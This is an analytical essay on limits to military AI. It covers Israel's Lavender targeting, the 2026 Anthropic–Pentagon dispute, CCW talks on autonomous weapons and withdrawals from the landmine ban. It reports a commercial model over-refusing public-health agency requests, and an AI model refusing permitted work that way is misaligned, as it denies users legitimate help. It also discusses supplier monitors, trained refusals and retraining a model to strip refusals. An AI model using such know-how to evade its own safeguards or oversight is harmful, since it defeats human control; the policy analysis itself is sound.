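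These claims all rest on testimony, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer. Abraham says he wants at least three sources for a claim when he has no documents, and often finds four or five. This sourcing makes it unlikely that one bitter officer invented the whole story, but it doesn't establish how common 20-second checks were. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test these claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

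### The military's account

The IDF rejects the main allegations. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) sets out the official procedure, in which a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike after an assessment of that particular attack. The procedure forbids treating a person as a target merely because his name is in Lavender. An Israeli military source in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* adds that lawyers review the plan before it reaches the commander, who can reconsider if new information arrives.

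Whether Lavender is an AI system or a database matters little here, because an officer can rubber-stamp the output of either. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and Abraham's sources describe what people did. But the IDF says its rules forbid relying on the tool alone, while the sources say the military gave officers permission to do roughly that. The IDF published its explanation in June 2024, updated it in October 2026, and refers in it to the regulations "in force", so it is weak evidence of what officers had permission to do in October 2023.

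A reservist who served in the air force's planning and operations directorate defends the process in *The airstrikes we canceled*, published in The Times of Israel. He calls the estimate of civilian deaths a brake and says that when it was high, planners chose a smaller bomb, changed the timing, gave a warning or cancelled the strike. There is no reason to doubt that this happened often. But he has served at various times over three years, and the worst allegations about Lavender concern the first weeks, when the pressure for targets was greatest.

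By late 2026 both sides agreed that numerical thresholds had existed. According to Great Reporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the military says the numbers determined how senior the approving officer had to be. It says that officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive compared with the military advantage, which is the test in international law. A soldier interviewed for a documentary remembers it differently, saying that "Twenty NAZA became the benchmark", where NAZA is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage.

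Suppose planners expected a strike on a junior fighter to kill 15 civilians. According to the military, a mid-ranking officer could decide whether to strike but had to refuse if 15 deaths were too many for so minor a target. According to the soldier, the strike would go ahead because 15 was below the limit of 20. If the strike was approved, the file would contain the same officer's approval under either account, so an investigator would need to know what the officer had considered.

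### Testimony and records from 2025 and 2026

That documentary, also called *NAZA*, appeared in September 2026. Abraham and his co-director, Rachel Szor, interviewed 24 anonymous Israeli military insiders. One says that commanders approved a strike on a single target, expecting it to kill 500 civilians. This figure is separate from the daily limit of 500. The IDF categorically denies ever planning or approving anything close to this. *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, in The Times of Israel, says the film gives no supporting evidence for the claim and criticises the directors for not asking the IDF to respond before release. The directors say they checked testimony against classified documents and spoke to more than 100 people. Without those documents, the figure of 500 rests on one insider's testimony, but the case that approval was lax doesn't depend on it.

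In October 2026 four soldiers gave the Israeli newspaper Haaretz further details. According to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, one said the military had brought reservists with no intelligence experience into its targeting directorate to look for "small fry", and that they marked people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. If this is true, human checking had become less reliable even where no algorithm was involved.

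The soldiers also described the bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023. The target, a Hamas battalion commander named Ibrahim Biari, was in a tunnel beneath several large buildings, but the IDF did not know which building he was under. It bombed the buildings above the tunnel with the residents still inside. One soldier said intelligence staff had expected 250 to 300 civilian casualties, so the decision went to the chief of staff, Israel's top military officer. The IDF says it expected about 100, according to tio.ch's *«Dopo il 7 ottobre allentate le regole sugli attacchi ai civili»*. Anews' *Israeli soldiers say ordered to drop heavy bombs on inhabited Gaza buildings* (2026) reports that the IDF told Haaretz it had replanned the strike several times to reduce the harm and that the damage exceeded its forecast. Even by the lower estimate, sending the decision to the chief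 of staff did not prevent an attack expected to harm about 100 civilians.

Some evidence does not depend on anonymous soldiers. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the London monitoring group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. This shows that very deadly strikes were common, but not what officers had expected beforehand. The IDF's own estimates would show this, but Airwars' director told Arab News in *Can an Israeli film change the debate* that militaries rarely publish them. Abraham also reported on an internal Israeli intelligence database that implied that 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians. The database is a stronger source than an interview, though the true share would be lower if the database left out dead fighters whom Israel had never identified.

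The IDF can also tighten approval just as quickly. In August 2026, at the request of Israel's political leaders and the US-backed body overseeing Gaza's future, it required the chief of staff to approve nearly every strike that was not against an immediate threat. Air strikes fell sharply. When talks with Hamas stalled a few weeks later, the head of Southern Command regained the power to approve most of them, according to World Israel News' *IDF reverses course on targeted killings in Gaza* (2026). The rank of the approving officer can clearly affect the number of strikes, at least when leaders want fewer.

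### What a lock would have checked

Lavender and Habsora were decision aids, not autonomous weapons. Officers approved the strikes, and aircrews or drone operators carried them out. Like the Patriot crews of 2003, some of these officers reportedly trusted the software too much. The case shows how little scrutiny a person's approval may involve, but not how readily a government would let a drone choose its own targets.

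An engineered lock would not have helped. Authorised people in Gaza did approve the targets, and a lock cannot check whether they read the intelligence or spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man. A drone that waits for its operator to choose from a list likewise offers little protection if the operator accepts the first option. Commanders can cause such cursory approval by demanding more targets per day, without changing any machine.

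Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* reports that critics inside the IDF have warned against relying too much on AI, and that the military answers that AI does not make decisions to open fire. The military's answer is probably true, but the critics worry about how well the people who make those decisions have checked the software's work.

A better safeguard would record how long an officer spent on each target and what evidence the officer opened. A superior or a court could then see that an approval took only 20 seconds. But the record would help only if someone read it, and The New York Times found that the IDF had often failed to review strikes afterwards or punish wrongdoing. Some of the pressure came from outside the IDF instead. According to +972's deputy editor, Abraham's reporting led one of the world's largest technology companies to block the Israeli military's access to its products.

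## Limits set by the supplier: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, an American AI company, wrote limits into its terms for the Pentagon in advance, whereas the technology company that blocked the Israeli military acted after its products were already in use. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the limits, and declared the company a risk to national security when it refused.

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, a program that can analyse and write text and carry out tasks through other software. It is very different from the small vision programs that steer Ukrainian drones. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. A model like this could still affect the choice of target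 by suggesting candidates to officers.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security problem at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

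In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment with Anthropic and asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

The word "lawful" restricts autonomous weapons less than it may seem to, because no American statute requires a person to select each target and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon can therefore loosen its own rules later and use the same product in new ways without asking the supplier.

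Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

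The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and told him "we are very close here".

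In his assessment, Michael accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denies that the company ever wanted a role in such decisions. Both men may be describing the same offer honestly. Anthropic would have seen an exception by telephone as more flexible than a flat ban, but it would have required an officer under attack to ask a company for permission.

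Breaking Defense traces the dispute to Anthropic questioning Claude's reported use in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran. The court record supports a weaker claim, that an unnamed Anthropic executive commented on one operation to a software vendor. It does not show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

### Two courts, two answers

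Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The statute in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no sign that Anthropic would do so. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

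On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. By then the Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a copy of Claude already in military hands, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This statute also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority held did not require malice. The majority attributed the designation to the failed negotiations, not to Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

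Other AI companies train and update their models too, so the majority's reasoning could apply to them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that it might even cover a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill. A supplier that wants to keep a limit now risks being excluded from other contractors' military work as well as losing its own contract with the Pentagon.

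Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court appears not to have ruled by early December, so one designation is void and the other stands. On 20 November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" and complained that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). Those limits are broader than the two in the court record, so he may have meant the terms for ordinary customers, which are stricter than the military ones.

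### What other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but *Our agreement with the Department of War* also describes technical limits. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safety software around them, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI does not put its models on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone) because someone could use them there for autonomous weapons.

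In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. The two companies had chosen different kinds of limit. Anthropic insisted on a promise it could not check, while OpenAI accepted broader wording and kept some ability to monitor and block what the customer did.

The Pentagon has also signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* reports that the Pentagon planned to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks. Hegseth's January order suggests that these contracts also permit any lawful use. But employees of OpenAI and Google,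 acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What a supplier can control

| Control | What the supplier can do | Once the customer runs a copy on its own network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Forbid certain uses | Still binding on paper, but the supplier may never learn of a breach |
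| Training to refuse | Make the model decline certain requests | Lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Access through the supplier's servers | Monitor requests, block them or cut the customer off | Lost |
| Updates | Change the model, or withhold a better one | The supplier can withhold the next version, but the old one keeps working |

Anthropic relied mainly on its contract to limit the military's use of Claude. Judge Lin found these limits "purely contractual" because the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is deployed. The military version includes a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. An officer who used Claude to choose targets would break the agreement, but Anthropic would find out only if somebody told it.

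A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them when it runs on the customer's network. This training is the nearest equivalent to an engineered lock, but it is much less precise. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. A model can also fail to refuse because the request does not show how the answer will be used. If someone asks it which of six vehicles in a photograph is a missile launcher, the answer might go to an analyst writing a report or straight to a drone. A customer with the model's files and enough skilled engineers could also retrain it not to refuse. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon could do this with its copy of Claude.

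Running the model on the supplier's own servers gives the supplier much more power. It also means that a drone cannot use the model after losing its link, which is when an army most wants autonomy. But a model in the cloud could pick a vehicle from surveillance images and send its position to a drone before the link is jammed. OpenAI's classifiers would then have to detect that the request was part of an attack.

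The Pentagon ended up worrying mainly about updates. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the danger of a new version. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Those tests might miss a well-hidden flaw, but Judge Lin noted that many other software suppliers could also try to hide one.

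### The clause on vendors in NSPM-11

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, also directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The clause would most affect access through the supplier's servers, because the supplier can switch them off. An agency could satisfy the clause by running its own copy. It could also make the supplier promise never to cut off access, but the supplier would still be physically able to. OpenAI's arrangement seems hard to reconcile with the clause unless the government's agreement to the safety software counts as approval.

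The clause is less clear about the other controls. A supplier would need approval to install a materially different model, but the clause does not oblige it to sell the next version. A trained refusal could "prevent use", though officials who had found it in testing and accepted the model anyway would struggle to call it unapproved. Under the memorandum, systems should also be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. An agency could cite that to demand a version without the refusal, or the right to do the retraining itself.

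Anthropic's contract terms arguably did not violate the clause, since they gave the company no way to stop anything. But the memorandum also tells agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense says such an exception could cover the National Security Agency's use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws.

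How strict the policy becomes depends on the wording of individual contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the government would have to carry out the policy contract by contract, and that she was waiting to see the actual clause.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander planning a mission with five AI tools might also have to check five sets of terms. Writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of something essential keeping control over lawful military uses.

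A Pentagon spokesman also said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If the Pentagon does not want to do what Anthropic feared, the company's limit would hardly have restricted the armed forces. But in targeting doctrine it approved two months later, the Pentagon said it may need completely autonomous systems, so the limit could soon have mattered.

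The Pentagon's second argument is that tools must not fail in war. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, called it "deeply sobering" that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is a serious concern if a model refuses requests unpredictably or a supplier can turn it off, but it is a weaker reason to object to a written promise about two uses, because a commander can know about the promise in advance and the promise cannot make the software stop.

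Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same unpredictability. A language model can make mistaken judgements, and these are more dangerous when it acts with little supervision. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argues that putting current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Amodei does not oppose such weapons in principle, and writes that they may prove critical to national defence. He says the Pentagon did not accept his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

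In peacetime, the Pentagon can reasonably argue that it tests its own weapons and does not need a supplier to tell it when one is ready. But in an emergency the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, and a warning from the people who built the model may then be some of the best evidence available. The warning is useful only if it is current, so a limit that Anthropic justified by the failings of its models in early 2026 needs a new justification as those models improve.

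The two positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. Elected officials can have the final say over the use of force without being able to make every company sell to them. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. The Pentagon argued that ordinary contract cancellation would not have kept Claude out of products sold by its other contractors. That is a real gap, but Judge Lin pointed out that existing procurement rules deal with risky subcontractors.

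### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence orders and prioritise them over other orders. Hegseth wanted to use it to obtain Claude without the two restrictions. It is less clear whether the act lets the government dictate a product's terms of use or make a company retrain a model. The dispute did not settle this, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

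The act's effect would depend on the type of limit. If the military already runs its own copy of the model, an order setting aside a contract term could take effect at once, but the armed forces could also ignore the term without an order. Removing a trained refusal takes engineering work, perhaps by people who object to it, so an order might not produce a usable model before the battle was over. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the company could comply within minutes by turning off a filter. It could also refuse and go to court, but the government might get what it wanted from a competitor long before a judge ruled.

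Courts may also be least willing to protect a supplier during a war. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation pending its decision in the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a conflict. In September it accepted that urgency excused the lack of a fuller hearing before the designation.

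Anthropic did not try to use the war as leverage. Amodei promised in March to supply the models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. This weakens the concern that the company would withdraw its models in the middle of a fight, but it also means the armed forces lost little at first by rejecting its terms.

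A supplier's refusal can therefore delay the removal of a safeguard, but mainly before a crisis. If a company declines to build or adapt a model for choosing targets, the Pentagon has to find another supplier and test its product. Trump allowed six months for replacing Claude, which suggests that replacing a model already used in many systems can take much longer than a battle. The delay is shorter if competitors have already accepted "any lawful use", and it may be negligible for small drones, whose makers can train their own vision software to run on cheap computers.

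Anthropic's refusal left an unusually public record. Newspapers reported the Pentagon's demand during the negotiations, and the lawsuits later added private emails and internal memos. But a refusal can expose a demand in this way only while the Pentagon still needs the supplier's agreement. Once a supplier has accepted "any lawful use" and handed over a copy of its model, the Pentagon could let the model choose targets without asking or telling the company.

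## A treaty on autonomous weapons, and what happened to the landmine ban

If a law required a person to choose each target, a contract that permits "any lawful use" would forbid the Pentagon from leaving the choice to a model. No treaty in force contains such a rule. Most governments want to negotiate one. In November 2026, diplomats in Geneva agreed to start developing a text but left open whether it would be binding. A treaty is harder to change than a Pentagon directive because no single government controls it. But a government can usually leave a treaty, and five European countries recently left the one that bans anti-personnel landmines.

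### The decision in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons there for 13 years. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations for a resolution calling for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

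Those five votes could not defeat the resolution, but the CCW talks in Geneva run by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that when the CCW's review conference opened on 16 November, Russia held it up by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. Delegates reached a compromise at 4.30 a.m. on 21 November. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The consensus rule still applies, so in 2028 one country could keep the text optional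 or block it.

Neither Russia nor the United States wanted binding rules. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control. The American delegate asked for several more years of expert work and for voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately stalled in November while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept.

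RBC-Ukraine lists China and Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China may be able to support a ban without giving up much. Its 2022 working paper proposed banning only weapons that meet all five of its conditions, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon after it starts, and few armies want such a weapon. Ukraine's position is harder to reconcile with its conduct, since its officials were reportedly discussing looser limits at home. But Ukraine is at war with Russia, so it has an obvious interest in a rule that binds both armies and much less in one that binds only its own.

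RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding rules, but in September the French delegate said that the next mandate could be for negotiations. The firmest supporters of binding rules were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which wanted a treaty within a year. By September, 76 states backed negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

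That majority could leave the CCW and write its own treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. India, South Korea and South Africa have warned against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty could be stricter because Russia and the United States could not block it, but they would probably not join it.

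### What the Red Cross would ban and what it would restrict

The best-known proposal came in 2021 from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, and has two tiers. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. The second would allow other autonomous weapons but limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack. An army could use them only where no civilians were present, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

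ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives draft wording for two of these rules. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, a phrase also used in the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The limit on targets would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A tank remains a military objective, but a bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only because of how the army is using it. If the soldiers get off and schoolchildren get on before the weapon arrives, the software may not detect the change.

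The proposal would let a Patriot crew use automatic mode against missiles. It would ban the mode that Ukrainian drones reportedly used in 2024, because those drones were meant to attack soldiers. It would also ban sending a drone to choose its own target at a petrol station, which is not military by nature. But it would allow drones to hunt tanks by themselves in a set area for a set time, if no civilians were there and somebody could still stop the drones. An army could therefore lawfully keep an autonomous mode for attacking tanks. In a crisis, the weak points would be the conditions on its use, especially supervision, which fails when jamming cuts the link.

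The ICRC has two arguments for banning weapons that target people. The first, made in a working paper, is that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. This argument gets weaker as recognition software improves. The second is that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line whatever the technology can do, as ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds told the radio network NPR. That argument persuades only people who share the moral view, and a government that expects to lose a war may not share it.

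### The September text on human control

In early September 2026, after 30 days of meetings over three years, the CCW's expert group adopted a non-binding list of "elements" for a possible instrument. Its definition of an autonomous weapon may be the most useful part. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose. Under that reading, a drone with an unused autonomous mode is an autonomous weapon whatever its users intend, whereas Directive 3000.09 could exempt it from senior review.

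The rest of the text makes less use of this definition than it could. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) included a paragraph calling on states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. In den Bosch removed that paragraph on 3 September. He explained in another United Nations transcript that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Human Rights Watch notes that the final version also dropped references to design and development. An army that followed the text could therefore build and keep an autonomous mode, and the rules would apply when somebody used it.

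The text does affirm that complying with the law takes human control and judgment. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that delegates argued at length over the wording. Israel objected to the older phrase "human judgement and control" because some readers might take it to mean continuous control, and preferred "control and human judgment". One proposal would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds.

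Israel's delegate said that people might exercise their judgment through a weapon's design, the limits they set for it and the decision to activate it. By that standard, as under the Pentagon's directive, even the 2024 Ukrainian test involved human judgment. The ICRC also accepts that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but its standard is stricter because it wants users to anticipate and limit what the weapon will do in a particular attack. A crew that expects its drones to kill everything they see can limit the effects only by knowing who is in the area. The September text is compatible with both readings, so a government could sign something very similar and still remove the operator from the loop.

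### What the law of war requires in an emergency

The law of war already restrains a commander who is thinking of switching on an autonomous mode. Governments wrote it for emergencies, so it has no general clause that lets them suspend it in one. Human rights treaties often have such a clause; the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, lets a state set aside some of its duties in wartime. Under the law of war, an army about to lose a city must still distinguish civilians from fighters, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

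The fullest statement of these rules is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States and Israel are not, but both accept distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A party that renounces the protocol during a war stays bound until the war ends.

An emergency can still change what the rules require in practice. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and less is feasible in ten seconds than in a day. A commander whose position is about to fall may also, in good faith, place more value on destroying a column of tanks, which changes the proportionality calculation. So a commander can make fewer checks and accept more civilian harm than usual without breaking either rule. Israel's military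 likewise maintains that its looser limits of October 2023 were lawful.

None of these rules mentions a human in the loop. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and many lawyers infer that people must make the judgments it calls for. It does not specify how long before the explosion they must make them, or whether they must have a particular vehicle in mind. A commander who sends a drone to search a valley has planned an attack. Whether the attack is lawful depends on what the commander had reason to believe about the drone's software and about who was in the valley. If two in three of the drone's attacks were likely to hit something harmless, as in the example in the section on terminal guidance, using it near a village would be very hard to justify, though using it in an empty desert might be lawful.

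The law also works mostly after the event. Hinds told NPR that the commander remains accountable, since nobody can hold a machine to account. But a prosecutor would need to learn what the commander knew, and outsiders often struggle even to establish whether a person or the software chose the target.

### Five countries leave the landmine ban

The 1997 landmine treaty, the Ottawa Convention, replaces such case-by-case judgments with a flat ban. Its parties commit never to use, make, acquire or stockpile anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. An anti-personnel mine is arguably a very simple autonomous weapon that targets people, since it explodes when somebody steps on it and no operator chooses the victim. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most of Europe did.

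A party may leave the landmine ban by giving the other parties and the UN Security Council six months' notice and a full explanation of its reasons. If it is at war when the six months run out, it remains bound until the war ends. Five countries, all bordering Russia, used this procedure in 2025.

| Country | Notified the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
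| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025. They argued that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice", but promised to keep obeying the law of war. Finland's government, which followed in April, described Russia as a long-term danger. Russia was not bound by the ban and was using mines heavily in Ukraine, so the ban denied the five countries a weapon that their most likely enemy would use against them.

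Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine ban, so sharing that border did not by itself determine whether a country left. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, which may have made the commitment easier to keep.

Ukraine could not leave so easily, because the convention's clause on armed conflict would have kept a withdrawal from taking effect until the war was over. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but in July Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several other parties objected. International law sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but that argument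 is weak here. The convention applies "under any circumstances" and has a clause about leaving during a war, so its drafters plainly anticipated that a party might be at war.

Ukraine's legal position probably made little difference at the front. The United States had agreed in November 2024 to send it anti-personnel mines, which the treaty bars its parties from acquiring. The clause kept Ukraine formally bound and made its breach visible, but no other party could make Ukraine comply, and few of its allies wanted to try.

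### What a treaty adds to a national rule

The five withdrawals took between nine and eleven months from first announcement to taking effect. The Israeli military changed its targeting limits within hours on 7 October 2023, and President Trump withdrew his predecessor's memorandum on military AI in a day. A treaty therefore causes a much longer delay, but only for a government that has not prepared. The five governments left while at peace so that they would be free of the treaty if war came. The wartime clause binds countries that are attacked by surprise, and a government that understands this may leave early or never join.

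The withdrawals were also public, unlike Israel's order. Each government had to explain its decision in writing, and each parliament debated it. Publicity gives opponents a chance to organise, but it changed very little in these countries because voters were afraid of Russia too. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18.

The diplomatic consequences are harder to measure. The UN Secretary-General and humanitarian groups protested, but no ally appears to have punished any of the five countries. The treaty did delay their decision to leave. All five stayed in the convention until 2025, although Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Some of that delay may reflect reluctance to leave first, since four of them eventually announced their decision together.

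A protocol on autonomous weapons inside the CCW would be slower to leave than the Ottawa Convention, because the CCW requires a year's notice and also keeps a party that is at war bound until the war ends. But it has another weakness that matters more to a country like Ukraine. Under Article 7, if one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it are bound only in their relations with one another. If Ukraine joined a protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia did not, Ukraine could use the banned weapons against Russia without giving notice, unless the protocol provided otherwise. That makes joining safer for Ukraine, but it removes the restraint in the war where it would matter most.

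### Counting mines and inspecting software

The landmine ban also had a physical effect that took longer to undo than the legal one. Each party had to destroy its stockpile within four years and report every year on what remained. Finland finished destroying more than a million mines in 2015. When it left the treaty, it regained the right to use mines but had to make or buy new ones first. Poland was in a similar position, and in December 2025 its officials said they planned to start producing anti-personnel mines again. The annual reports also let other countries see when a party fell behind, as Ukraine did when it missed its 2010 deadline for destroying Soviet-era mines.

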